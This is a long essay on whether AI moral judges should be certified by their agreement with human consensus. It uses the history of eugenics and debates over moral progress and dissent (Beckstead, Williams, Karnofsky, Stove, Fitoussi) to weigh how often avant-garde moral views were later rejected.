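# Eugenics and other avant-garde moral positions later rejected

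## What agreement tests are and what eugenics was

Eugenics is a programme to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. Many educated reformers of the early twentieth century thought it humane and scientific, and legislatures in the United States and Europe wrote it into law. Later generations of educated people, including the reformers' heirs, considered it a disgrace. It is the best-documented example of a moral view once considered enlightened and later rejected.

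One current proposal is to trust an AI as a moral judge only if its verdicts agree with human consensus. How often avant-garde moral positions have later been rejected bears on this proposal. The rule would exclude some of the best judges if the people who broke with prevailing opinion in the past were mostly right, but mainly bad ones if they were mostly wrong.

### Why moral judges are hard to check

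For this proposal, a moral judge is any person or system that gives verdicts on what people ought to do. People can check a weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather that follows, but they can't check a moral judge this way, because no later event settles whether a verdict was correct and no book lists the correct answers. A layperson could work through each moral question alone and compare answers with the judge's, but someone able to do that reliably would hardly need the judge. Philosophers have had similar doubts about moral expertise since Plato.

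One partial solution is to watch what happens to people who take a judge's advice. If a man follows a friend's advice about his marriage, changes nothing else, and finds a year later that the quarrels have stopped, he has some evidence that the advice was good. This method works tolerably in private life, but it works badly when the people harmed by a verdict did not ask for it, as was the case for the patients affected by eugenic laws.

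The same problem arises with AI. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog observes that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. This leaves no simple way to mark an AI's answers right or wrong, but the essay describes two ways around the problem. Philosophers could grade an AI on how well it reasons, whether or not they share its conclusions. Or developers could build several AIs with different habits of reasoning, find out which does best in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask that AI the moral questions. The essay credits the second plan to Carl Shulman.

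Bentham's Bulldog concedes that each plan has a gap. Impeccable reasoning from a bad starting intuition can lead to a bad conclusion, and the habits that make a good forecaster may not make a good moralist. A further difficulty is that grading by competence still partly rewards agreement with the graders. Bentham's Bulldog sensibly allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is evidence of bad reasoning, but graders can judge whether a moral answer is badly wrong only by their own moral views.

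### The agreement test and its terms

An *agreement test* certifies a moral judge, human or AI, if enough of the judge's verdicts match those of a chosen human panel. A *settled case* is a moral question that testers use as a test item because nearly everyone on the panel agrees on it. For example, nearly everyone thinks it wrong to set fire to a cat for fun, and a candidate who thinks otherwise has shown something alarming. Most large-scale evaluations of AI ethics already work roughly like agreement tests, since they score how often a model picks the same answer as human annotators. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes and criticizes this practice.

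People who use such a test hope that a judge who is sound on settled cases, such as the burning cat, will also be sound on the unsettled ones, where people do want help. How good this extrapolation is depends partly on who sits on the panel and when, so *consensus* here means the verdict that most members of a named group give at a named date. The consensus of Indiana's legislators in 1907 may be quite different from that of Indiana's voters or of American biologists in the same year.

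Suppose the residents of an apartment building use an agreement test to choose someone to settle quarrels between neighbours. They pick twenty old disputes on which nearly all of them agree, and they ask each candidate to judge each one. The residents are right about nineteen of the disputes. In the other, they wrongly think a family should keep its disabled son out of the shared garden because he makes visitors uncomfortable.

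Ruth gives the residents' answer on all twenty. Daniel gives it on nineteen but disagrees about the garden, saying the boy has as much right to it as anybody. Helen also gives it on nineteen, including the garden, but disagrees about a landlord who opened his tenants' letters, which she thinks he was entitled to do.

Ruth is a *conventional judge*, one whose verdicts follow consensus. Daniel is a *foresighted judge*, one who departs from consensus and is right. Helen is a *mistaken dissenter*, one who departs from consensus and is wrong. Daniel has made no errors, Ruth has made one and Helen has made two, yet Ruth scores twenty while Daniel and Helen each score nineteen. Daniel and Helen both fail if the pass mark is twenty and both pass if it is nineteen. The residents cannot tell the two apart from their scores, because to them each appears to have made exactly one mistake.

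"Foresighted" here does not mean good at predicting what people will think later, because Daniel's verdict is right whether or not the neighbours ever agree with it. These are also not permanent types of person, since someone can be foresighted about slavery and badly mistaken about heredity.

A *vanguard position*, or avant-garde position, is a moral view that educated reformers hold ahead of, or against, prevailing opinion. The view may be correct or mistaken. Much dissent is of other kinds. A man who wants to bring back public flogging also disagrees with the consensus, but people who worry about silencing moral pioneers do not usually have him in mind.

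### The dispute

Critics of agreement tests worry that the tests mainly penalize judges who are ahead of their time. Defenders reply that moral vanguards have often been wrong, and that most people who thought they were ahead of their time were mistaken.

The critics' worry has several current forms. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, fears that AIs will lock in the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans, and wants AIs that sometimes hold moral views people do not. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral track record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Both arguments rely on the claim that majorities have sometimes been terribly wrong, which hardly anyone disputes, and neither requires that dissenters are usually right.

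Defenders point out that the dissenters people can name today are largely those whose causes won, such as the abolitionists and the suffragists, while the champions of failed causes have mostly been forgotten. Judging dissenters in general by the famous ones is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a group by the members still remembered. Eugenics is an exception. It was repudiated, but people remember it because it left behind statutes, court rulings, learned societies and a great many victims.

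### What eugenics was

The British scientist Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in a footnote in 1883, which the statistician Karl Pearson reprints in *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton wanted a brief name for "the science of improving stock" and took it from the Greek *eugenes*, good in stock, having earlier tried "viriculture". The science would cover not only judicious marriages but every influence that gave "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the rest. From the start, Galton also presented eugenics as the kinder course, asking whether people might have a duty to replace "inefficient human stock" with better strains, and so advance evolution with less distress than nature would cause if left alone.

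*Positive eugenics* means encouraging births among people judged fit, and *negative eugenics* means discouraging or preventing births among people judged unfit. The philosopher Robert A. Wilson, in *Eugenics*, instead distinguishes between increasing desirable traits and decreasing undesirable ones. Positive eugenics could look harmless. At American county fairs, families competed for prizes much as livestock did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014).

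Negative eugenics relied on four main measures:

- Segregation: authorities confined people they called "feeble-minded", a loose label that took in many poor or unconventional women, and kept the sexes apart so that they would have no children.
- Marriage bans: Connecticut passed one in 1896, and a 1905 Indiana law, which the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis describes, forbade marriage to the "mentally deficient", to habitual drunkards and to people with a transmissible disease.
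- Sterilization, often by force.
- Immigration limits: eugenicists advised the United States Congress on the Immigration Act of 1924, and warned it of "inferior stock" from southern and eastern Europe.

Sterilization did the most to shape the eugenics movement's later reputation, and its legal history begins in Indiana. In the late 1890s Harry C. Sharp, the doctor at the state reformatory, began sterilizing young prisoners because he believed the operation would curb unwanted behaviour. According to a roadside marker, the Indiana Historical Bureau's *Sterilization & Eugenics* (2017), Sharp had performed more than 200 of these operations by 1907 and was by then promoting them as a eugenic measure.

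In 1907 Indiana enacted the world's first eugenic sterilization law, which covered "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists" in state institutions. Macmillan's *Indiana Sterilization Law (1907)* reproduces the law's opening assertion that "Heredity plays a most important part in the transmission of crime, idiocy, and imbecility".

Indiana's new governor, Thomas R. Marshall, stopped the sterilizations in 1909, and the state's supreme court struck down the law in 1921 because it denied due process, according to an earlier marker, the Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007). The legislature passed a replacement in 1927 that allowed appeals to the courts. That same year, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization in Virginia in *Buck v. Bell*. Indiana did not repeal its sterilization laws until 1974. By then the state had sterilized about 2,500 people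 in its custody, according to the full inscription in the Historical Marker Database's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law*.

German scientists and officials had meanwhile visited the United States to learn its methods. The Nazis began with marriage bans and forced sterilization, went on to kill patients in institutions, and then murdered some six million Jews, which they presented as a matter of the nation's health. After 1945, eugenics societies in many countries changed their names and moderated their aims. But involuntary eugenic sterilization continued in the United States, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates its official end to the late 1970s.

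Some people today defend a milder descendant of eugenics called *liberal eugenics*, the view that parents may choose their children's genes, without state compulsion. They condemn the old programmes, but do not think the wish for healthier or more gifted children is what made those programmes wrong.

### What "later rejected" means

*Repudiation* is the rejection of a position by later educated people, including the heirs of those who once held it. Repudiation does not by itself prove the position wrong, because educated opinion can change in response to a war, a shift in fashion, or the embarrassment of sharing a belief with a defeated enemy, as well as new evidence or better arguments.

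Galton's reputation depends on the date of the assessment, because people have judged the same words against a changing consensus. His 1883 book received a thoroughly hostile review in the *Guardian*, on religious grounds. Pearson, who wrote some forty years later and admired Galton greatly, explained the hostility by saying that the world "was not ripe for such a doctrine". He thus presented Galton as a foresighted judge whom a conventional critic had failed to understand. Most educated readers now would call Galton a mistaken dissenter and would think that the reviewer had the stronger position, whatever the quality of the theology.

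Anyone who counts how often vanguards were right needs a standard to judge them by, and in practice this is nearly always the educated consensus of the present. By that standard present opinion is always right, so the count can never include a case in which an earlier generation was right and the present one is wrong. A good idea that people abandoned for bad reasons would count as another past error.

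Critics and defenders of agreement tests both use present consensus to judge past moral positions. Critics do this when they list the abolitionists among the foresighted, and defenders do it when they list the eugenicists among the mistaken. This is a little awkward for both sides. Critics hold that present consensus is a poor guide to what is right, yet they use it to decide who was right in 1850. Defenders trust present consensus, but every older consensus it overturns is another example of a majority that was wrong.

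Still, the comparison between past and present is not arbitrary. Later people often know more. Many eugenicists believed that poverty, vagrancy and prostitution were inherited traits, which was a factual mistake as well as a moral one. Later people have also seen what the policies did. And moral change usually grows out of complaints that the older society could have understood by its own standards, so the present has partly learned from the past rather than just replaced its rules.

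But every generation, including Pearson's, could tell a similar story about itself, and people today have their own biases that are hard for them to notice.

The count requires only that today's opinion be the better guide on the particular questions at issue. For compulsory sterilization the case looks strong, since even advocates of liberal eugenics, who sympathize more than most with the original aim, agree that the old programmes were wrong. The case may be a good deal weaker for other abandoned causes, so the assumption needs examining, starting with the reasons people turned against eugenics.

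## The argument that agreement tests punish foresight

Critics of agreement tests start from history, which they take as evidence that any panel drawn today probably shares some serious moral errors.

### The induction from past error

The philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), makes the historical argument in two steps. First, people in the past made widespread, correlated and biased moral errors, even on matters where they felt very confident. Second, by induction, people today make similar errors and feel just as confident about some of them. As evidence for the first step, Beckstead cites the history of opinion about the treatment of various groups, including children, women, slaves, ethnic minorities, gay people, animals and prisoners.

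Beckstead calls moral errors widespread if they affect a large share of a person's moral reasoning, correlated if they follow a pattern, so that a person can't escape them by thinking about variations on the same case, and biased if they don't average out to a reasonable view. He compares two compasses. The needle of the first wobbles evenly around north, so someone who takes enough readings can average out the wobble. The needle of the second has been reset to wobble around some other direction, so the average will be wrong however many readings anyone takes. In the same way, asking Roman slave owners for their verdicts on a hundred disputes between masters and slaves wouldn't average out their bias.

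Beckstead agrees that knowing much more than our ancestors did should reduce moral error, but doubts that it removes most of it. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people tend to reach moral judgments through unconscious emotional processes and look for reasons afterwards. If so, people who can no longer claim that animals feel no pain may find another excuse for mistreating them. People also ignore facts that are easy to look up. For example, typical Americans believe that about 20% of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, when the true figure is below 1%.

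Beckstead admits that these replies are speculative. He has firmer evidence that expertise does little to prevent moral error, since Aristotle endorsed slavery and Kant defended atrocious opinions about women and about children born outside marriage. Mill did far better on several of the same questions. A panel of philosophers might therefore make fewer errors than a panel of voters, but it would probably still make some.

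Evan G. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, draws the stronger conclusion that present-day Western society is probably committing a serious, large-scale wrong for which many of its members share responsibility. One of his reasons is an induction like Beckstead's. The Romans congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Hundreds of generations have believed their values were right, and Williams thinks it naive to suppose that the present generation is the first to be correct.

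His other reason rests on probability rather than history. Suppose someone is 95% confident in each of 15 independent propositions, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, and the same claim about the number of people in prison and about the rich world's response to global poverty. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46%. So this person should think it more likely than not that at least one is false, while remaining confident in each.

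The figure of 46% assumes that the propositions are independent, but Beckstead argues that moral errors have common causes. If so, they tend to occur together, which makes it more likely that a society has made none of the 15 mistakes, and also more likely that it has made many at once. Williams, however, notes that some possible errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which makes it harder to avoid them all. He also thinks a full list would have far more than 15 entries. The exact probability is unknown, but it seems hard to deny that present consensus is wrong about something important.

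Neither argument shows where the errors are, so both give people a reason to doubt the panel but no reason to trust any particular person who disagrees with it.

### Looking for the errors in advance

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), asked whether people can guess which present practices their descendants will find incomprehensible. He suggested three signs of such a practice. People have already heard the arguments against it, as they had with slavery for centuries. Its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity rather than make a moral case. Its supporters avoid learning things that would trouble them, as buyers of sugar and cotton avoided thinking about the slaves who produced these goods.

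Appiah's candidates were the prison system, industrial meat production, the isolation of the elderly in institutions, and damage to the environment. Duncan Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, thought this a good list and added several causes of his own. A conservative reader, in Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots*, argued that the three signs apply most clearly to abortion, which Appiah had not mentioned. So people with opposite politics can use the same signs to predict their own vindication. Appiah warned that contemporaries can find it hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition, the American campaign to ban alcohol.

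Holden Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics* (2022), proposed a more systematic method. He thinks that ethics based on common sense has a horrible track record, because common sense consists largely of intuitions that people absorb from those around them. He wants to make decisions that will look better than this after a great deal of moral progress, whether society's or his own. His method has three parts:

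- Systemization: derive moral verdicts from a few principles that have survived close examination, and do not judge each case by its own intuition.
- Thin utilitarianism: weigh all benefits and harms on one consistent scale, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm.
- Sentientism: count the interests of anything that can feel pleasure or suffering, including animals and possibly some AIs.

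In support, Karnofsky points to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who died in 1832. Bentham wanted to abolish slavery, decriminalize homosexual acts and give women equal rights long before most people did. This is suggestive but, as Karnofsky admits, far from conclusive. Bentham may have been an unusually good judge who would have reached the same views without utilitarianism.

A judge that followed this method would often disagree with a panel of ordinary voters. It might hold that reducing farm animals' suffering matters more than many causes the voters care about. Karnofsky finds such conclusions uncomfortable too, but suspects that much of the discomfort comes from a wish not to seem weird. He does not fully endorse the method, and in practice compromises between it and common sense. He told fellow effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources,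 that half his reason for writing *Future-proof ethics* was to show them the limits of such a system.

### Condorcet

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who went into politics, is a good model of the foresighted judge. In the 1780s he was a leading member of the Society of the Friends of the Blacks, which campaigned against the slave trade and slavery. In 1790 he published an essay arguing that women should have the rights of citizens, including the vote. Three years later he attacked the Jacobins, the radical party then in power, for a constitution that placed too few checks on central authority. They denounced him as a traitor. He wrote a history of human progress during his months in hiding and died in a prison cell in 1794.

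The deputies of the National Assembly in 1790 would have marked Condorcet down on several questions where most educated people now think he was right. One was women's suffrage, and French women did not vote until 1945. Critics of agreement tests choose him with hindsight, so they can be accused of survivorship bias, and one man's record does not show what share of dissenters are right. But his case does show that foresighted judges can exist, and that they can disagree sharply even with other reformers.

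### What the scoring does

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no items and the panel is wrong on 8 of them. A perfect judge, who answers every item correctly, agrees with the panel on 92. A conventional judge agrees on all 100. If the pass mark is 95, the conventional judge passes and the perfect judge fails.

A judge must share some of the panel's errors to pass this test. The passing score of 95 allows five disagreements, and the panel made eight errors. Even a judge who disagrees only where the panel is wrong must therefore repeat at least three of its errors.

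The testers could lower the pass mark to 92. The perfect judge would then pass, but so would a judge who shared all 8 of the panel's errors and made 8 more. Both would score 92, though the first would have 100 correct answers and the second 84.

Now suppose the testers keep only settled cases, and the panel is wrong on just 1 item in 100. A perfect judge scores 99 and passes if the pass mark is 95. The test still excludes anyone who disagrees with the panel on more than five items, and at least five of those disagreements must be mistakes. A pass mark somewhat below 100 therefore does little to penalize foresight on settled cases, but the same mark on a mixture of settled and disputed cases can rule out the best judge available.

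A pass mark of 100 would be a mistake even on settled cases. If the testers are 99% sure of the panel's verdict on each of 100 independent items, then by Williams's arithmetic the panel has only about a 37% chance of being right on all of them, so a perfect judge would be more likely to fail than to pass.

Beckstead compares moral theories to curves fitted to data. A curve drawn through every data point usually predicts badly because it reproduces measurement errors, and a simpler curve that misses a few points often does better. Beckstead thinks philosophers should likewise be slow to reject a theory over a few counterexamples, especially if those counterexamples are similar. Testers could apply the same reasoning to a moral judge by checking whether its disagreements are spread over many kinds of case or concentrated in one.

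A panel's bias affects scores more when many items concern the same subject. If ten of the settled cases concern women's rights and the panel is wrong about women, the perfect judge loses ten points over one moral disagreement. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't help. On a test of 200 items with 16 panel errors, the perfect judge scores 184, which is still 92%. Testers can limit the damage by taking only a few items from each subject.

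A harder problem is that near-unanimity does not guarantee accuracy. In France in 1790, educated people already disagreed about slavery, so testers who kept only settled cases would probably have dropped it. But hardly any deputy thought women should vote, so testers would have kept that question, with the wrong answer. Using only settled cases protects dissenters on questions that are already controversial, but not on those where almost everyone disagrees with them. The assumption of 1 error in 100 may be reasonable for cases like setting fire to a cat, but agreement alone can't establish it.

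How people use the scores also matters. A developer who picks the highest-scoring AI will choose the conventional judge over the perfect one on both versions of the test, by 100 to 92 or by 100 to 99. A developer who trains an AI to raise its score likewise has an incentive to remove its correct disagreements. Using a pass mark instead would at least treat all AIs that score above it the same.

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, worry that once such machines are in use, people, who tend to prefer machines that share their values, may come to rely on a machine's moral advice where they might have listened to a reformer. Kenward and Sinclair compare this with English employment law, in which rules made for masters and servants outlived that relationship. Williams shares this concern and recommends that societies keep their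 policies easy to change. He cites as a warning the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject.

Yet Kenward and Sinclair don't think engineers should simply program more progressive values. Engineers would have to choose those values themselves, which would have less democratic legitimacy than following prevailing norms, and users might resent a machine that seemed to lecture them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a more modest position, treating human preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave but not as the final standard. An agreement test can fit this position if testers treat a low score as a reason to examine the judge's arguments, but it fits badly if they treat the panel's verdicts as correct by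 definition.

### Whether later opinion is better or merely different

The argument assumes that a judge can be ahead of consensus in some sense that matters. Some of Karnofsky's readers doubted this. They said that future people will have different views and will look down on the present, just as people now look down on the past, but that these changes may be random. On this view, Condorcet just happened to hold opinions that later became popular. The problem also arises over much shorter periods. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI should follow when the same people change their moral preferences over time.

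Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* (2022), replies that by progress he means changes that the reader has good reason to consider improvements, not just whatever changes come next. Such changes might be improvements because they come closer to an objective moral truth, or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. Unlike Williams, Karnofsky does not assume that there are objective moral truths. He cares what a future version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He expects most readers, whatever their theory of ethics, to agree that the growing acceptance of homosexuality was an improvement.

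The distinction between progress and the passage of time is sound. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, and nobody has to call the restoration progress because it came later. The objection also hurts defenders of agreement tests more than it helps them. If no moral change is ever an improvement, then no judge has foresight, but no dissenter is mistaken either, and the eugenicists' views were merely different from those of the people who later condemned them.

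Karnofsky's reply gives less guidance on which changes are improvements, since it leaves that to the reader. By that standard, Pearson, an admirer of Galton, could have counted Indiana's sterilization law as progress. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* expresses hope that new facts could settle most moral disagreements, including many that look like pure differences of value. But it also says that nobody has a theory of what makes an argument for a moral position good. Without such a theory, people can't easily check whether their descendants have reasoned better or have just found different arguments persuasive.

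Kenward and Sinclair offer a criterion for moral progress that does not mention dates. They count a change in values as progress if it changes people's behaviour in ways that make catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They intend this as one sufficient condition, so it leaves many changes unclassified. It gives a reason not to count compulsory sterilization as progress merely because its supporters promised less suffering. But it relies on human rights, which they acknowledge are open to dispute, and the legislators who passed the Indiana law evidently did not think that prisoners had a right to have children.

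Critics can reasonably say that some judges reach correct moral views before their contemporaries do, even if the critics can't prove which changes count as progress. But to give those judges full marks, testers would need to know which of the panel's verdicts were wrong, and then they could correct the answer key.

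## The argument that most moral dissenters are mistaken

Even if testers can't tell which of the panel's verdicts are wrong, they can ask how often people who disagree with a panel are right. Defenders of agreement tests think such people are seldom right, and that survivorship bias has hidden this from the critics.

### Survivorship bias

Martin Luther King said that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. In *These Progressive Ideas Flopped. They're Still Dangerous* (2024), the American economist Oren Cass argues that this saying has made young activists confident that any radical idea they take up will one day be conventional wisdom. He thinks the arc appears to bend this way because of survivorship bias. History books cover successes such as the civil rights movement and the New Deal's protections for workers, but people soon forget the many bold ideas that were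 "not ahead of their time but simply foolish".

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose reformers take up 100 causes, 20 of them right and 80 mistaken. A century later, people remember 15 of the right ones, because they won, and 5 of the mistaken ones, because they did spectacular harm. Three quarters of the remembered causes were right, compared with a fifth of all the causes.

People make a related mistake about themselves. The writer James O'Malley, in *You can't always tell when you're on the right side of history* (2024), would like to think he would have joined the civil rights march from Selma to Montgomery in 1965. But he suspects that someone like him, without knowing the future, would more likely have stayed out of it, and might not even have been sure the cause was right.

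However, survivorship bias doesn't by itself show that most dissenters were mistaken. The same list of 15 right causes and 5 mistaken ones could have come from 80 right causes and 20 mistaken ones, if most of the right causes failed because their opponents were powerful. People forget right causes that failed as well as mistaken ones, so defenders of the argument need another reason to think that most of the forgotten causes were mistaken.

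### Dissent in every direction

In *Are Social Elite Moral Experts* (2016), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that intellectuals might seem in retrospect to have been ahead of their time even if they had no special insight. Part of their job is to question existing norms, so they may reject them in all directions, "good, bad, and sideways", which he calls a random walk. Later generations would remember the intellectuals whose views they share and forget those who called for eugenics, more colonies, nudist communes or forcible religious conversion. Schwitzgebel offers this only as a possibility, and he is inclined to believe that there has been real moral progress.

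If dissent were random, it would usually be wrong. Someone who disagrees with a panel on yes-or-no questions picked at random will be right in 8% of those disagreements if the panel is wrong about 8 questions in 100, and in 1% if it is wrong about only 1. Beckstead and Williams argue that present consensus is wrong about some important things, not most things, so defenders of the argument against dissenters can accept their conclusion and still expect random dissent to usually be wrong.

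Real dissenters presumably do better than chance, but to be right in more than half of their disagreements, they must be over 11.5 times as likely to disagree on an item where the panel is wrong as on one where it is right (92 divided by 8). A judge who spots 4 of the panel's 8 errors has done something impressive, but if the same judge makes 5 new errors among the other 92 items, the judge has made 9 errors in all to the panel's 8. On yes-or-no items, a judge whose disagreements are mostly mistaken is always less accurate than the panel.

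The conservative Australian philosopher David Stove makes a more sweeping argument in *The Columbus Argument* (Commentary, 1987). People often say that society should welcome innovators, because every improvement needed one and they have always met with hostility. Stove replies that every change for the worse needed an innovator too. He thinks the case for welcoming innovators persuades people only because those who make it mention Columbus, Copernicus and Galileo and leave out Robespierre, Lenin and Pol Pot.

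Stove also claims that harmful innovators must always far outnumber helpful ones. He argues that someone who tries to repair a television without understanding it will almost certainly make it worse. A society is far more complex than a television, and in his view nobody understands it well enough to repair it. He therefore puts the odds against a successful reform at something like billions to one.

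Those odds would also have applied to the abolition of slavery, which suggests that the reasoning is flawed. Reformers usually begin with a particular harm rather than changing things at random. Many of them want to stop a practice, which can take less knowledge than designing a new one, just as a person who knows nothing about televisions can still unplug one that is smoking.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), answer a similar argument, in which conservatives compare society to a seamless web or a house of cards. They point out that a society that fragile could never have adapted to new circumstances, and they think a modular building is a better comparison. They also deny that a norm's long survival is good evidence that it is beneficial. Duelling persisted after most duellists had recognized how destructive it was, because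 the first man to refuse a challenge would have been disgraced. People have also predicted disaster from many reforms that turned out fairly well, including interracial marriage and in vitro fertilization. Buchanan and Powell do agree that anyone who wants to abandon a norm should take the risk of unintended harm seriously.

Stove's main target was the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) asks society to allow "different experiments of living". Mill's reason is that people are fallible and that most of their truths are only half-truths. His argument doesn't require most experiments to succeed, so Stove's odds would not refute it even if they were right. But Mill was arguing that people should be free to hold unusual opinions and act on them at their own risk, while an agreement test is meant for deciding whose moral advice other people should rely on. Someone could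 consistently agree with Mill that society should tolerate every dissenter without wanting to certify any of them.

### Whether intelligence makes dissenters more accurate

The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Schwitzgebel was answering, thinks that reformers do have special insight. He thinks intelligent and reflective people are better at seeing the errors in prevailing norms, and that this is why so many reformers have been authors, professors and other influential people. If so, educated dissenters may choose their disagreements well enough to be right more often than the panel.

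Schwitzgebel doubts this for several reasons. People in elite professions benefit from existing arrangements, so it would be surprising if they were unusually keen to change them. They may look like the natural reformers only because they have better opportunities to promote the reforms they want. Even if they are ahead of other people on equal rights, they may lag in kindness or humility.

In *Why intellectuals fail*, published in French in 2025, the French essayist Samuel Fitoussi goes further and argues that intellectuals are especially prone to error. He starts from a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reason evolved partly to find the truth and partly to manage a person's reputation. Fitoussi calls the ability to adopt true beliefs epistemic rationality, and the tendency to adopt beliefs that other people approve of social rationality. When a mistake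 has few consequences for the people who make it, they tend to follow social rationality.

Fitoussi says intellectuals are in this position. A baker whose bread doesn't rise loses customers, but a theorist can recommend central planning for a lifetime and never suffer from it. The theorist can, however, lose the good opinion of colleagues, who are often friends. Fitoussi cites Philip Tetlock's study of several hundred political and economic experts, whose forecasts over twenty years were barely better than random guesses. Their mistakes had almost no effect on their reputations.

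In the second part of *Why intellectuals fail*, Fitoussi describes experiments which suggest that intelligence is little protection. In one, published in 1991, psychologists asked students to list arguments on both sides of questions such as whether bigger school budgets would improve education. Students with higher IQs produced more arguments for the side they already favoured, but no more for the other side.

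In another experiment, a researcher asked Americans about halting immigration from five Muslim countries. The researcher told them that the chance that an immigrant from one of these countries was a terrorist was 0.00004%, and the chance that a terrorist came from one of them was 72%. Opponents of the halt thought the first number was more relevant, and supporters chose the second. The researcher then asked about banning automatic weapons, using the same percentages. This time, 0.00004% was the chance that such a weapon would be used in a mass shooting, and 72% was the chance that a mass shooter had used one. Many people now preferred the kind of statistic they had just dismissed, and those with the highest IQs were the most likely to switch.

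These findings are a difficulty for Huemer because they suggest that a clever person's ability to defend an unusual moral view is weak evidence that the view is correct. Paul Rehren and Charlie Blunden, in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), argue that nobody knows whether reasoning has driven moral progress at all.

But the findings don't show that intellectuals are wrong more often than other people. Tetlock studied forecasts, not moral verdicts, and Fitoussi mentions in a footnote that undergraduates at Berkeley did even worse than chance. The students with high IQs were better than the others at arguing their own side and no worse at seeing the opposing one.

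Fitoussi's theory is also at least as much a criticism of consensus as of dissent. He writes that people today descend from the crowd that condemned Galileo, not from Galileo. If people adopt the views their neighbours approve of, a panel's near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears, because its members haven't reached their verdicts independently.

The theory fits a vanguard best when its members conform to one another. Educated reformers can disagree with the general public while agreeing with everyone in their social circle, where the vanguard position is the socially safe one. Fitoussi adds that highly educated people's opinions on one issue predict their opinions on others unusually well, which suggests that they adopt opinions in bundles. A vanguard's errors may therefore be correlated, just as Beckstead says society's errors are.

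Some dissenters suffer for their opinions. Simon Leys wrote in the 1970s about the human toll of Mao's rule in China, while much of the French intelligentsia admired Mao. According to Fitoussi, a smear campaign ended Leys's chances of an academic career. Leys had little social reason to dissent, so by Fitoussi's own theory his view deserves more weight than that of an intellectual whose friends all agree. But many people have also suffered for foolish beliefs, so suffering for an opinion suggests foresight without proving it.

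Several of these writers have open political commitments. Stove wrote in defence of conservatism. Cass founded a conservative think tank, American Compass, but he can be just as blunt about the right. In Harvard Gazette's *How free-market policymakers got it all wrong for decades* (2024), he says the deregulation and free trade Republicans favoured "did not work". Fitoussi told Yann Costa, in *Under certain conditions, intelligence predisposes to error* (2025), that as a "right-liberal" he mostly analyses the errors of left-wing and illiberal intellectuals. He told another interviewer, Alexandre Gilbert, that his book concentrates on the period from 1945 to the fall of the Berlin Wall, when he says the left dominated intellectual life and made the most visible mistakes.

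Their politics probably affect which examples they choose, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. A book about intellectuals who were mistaken can't show how often intellectuals are mistaken, just as a book about abolitionists can't show how often reformers are right. Stove's complaint that Mill's admirers relied on a one-sided set of examples also applies to lists of failures.

### Whether knowing about past mistakes helps

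Perhaps people who have studied past moral errors can avoid repeating them, and *Avoiding Moral Fads?*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, discusses how. Its examples are eugenics, the lobotomy and recovered memory therapy. The lobotomy's inventor won a Nobel Prize, and recovered memory therapy led to false accusations of child abuse in the 1980s and 1990s. The author would like to say that the effective altruism movement would have rejected eugenics when many scientists and doctors supported it, but isn't confident that it would have.

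One commenter pointed out that the economist John Maynard Keynes was a director of the British Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944, so intelligence evidently didn't keep people from supporting eugenics. Another thought that anyone who can't name several of their own opinions that most people find abhorrent or stupid would probably have gone along with the errors of the past. A third suggested that people imagine one of their popular beliefs is as unpopular as eugenics is now, and see whether they feel less attached to it. Contrarians would instead imagine that one of their unpopular beliefs is popular.

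Commenters who tried to name today's equivalent of eugenics gave very different answers, including eating meat, campaigns against malaria, the failure to release genetically modified mosquitoes that might end malaria, and medical treatment for transgender children. Two commenters disagreed on the basic facts about that last example. All of the commenters knew what had happened with eugenics, but they still drew different conclusions about the present.

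The debate only partly supports defenders of agreement tests. It suggests that people who try to be foresighted will often be mistaken, since the commenters' guesses conflict and can't all be right. But the post presents eugenics as the scientific and medical orthodoxy of its day. If that's right, an agreement test with a panel of scientists would have favoured eugenicists.

Buchanan and Powell's warning carries particular weight because they are politically liberal and believe that humanity has made much moral progress. They take care not to suggest that an elite should use their theory to guide everyone else, because history offers many examples of the dangers of claiming moral expertise. They also say that further progress toward justice is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

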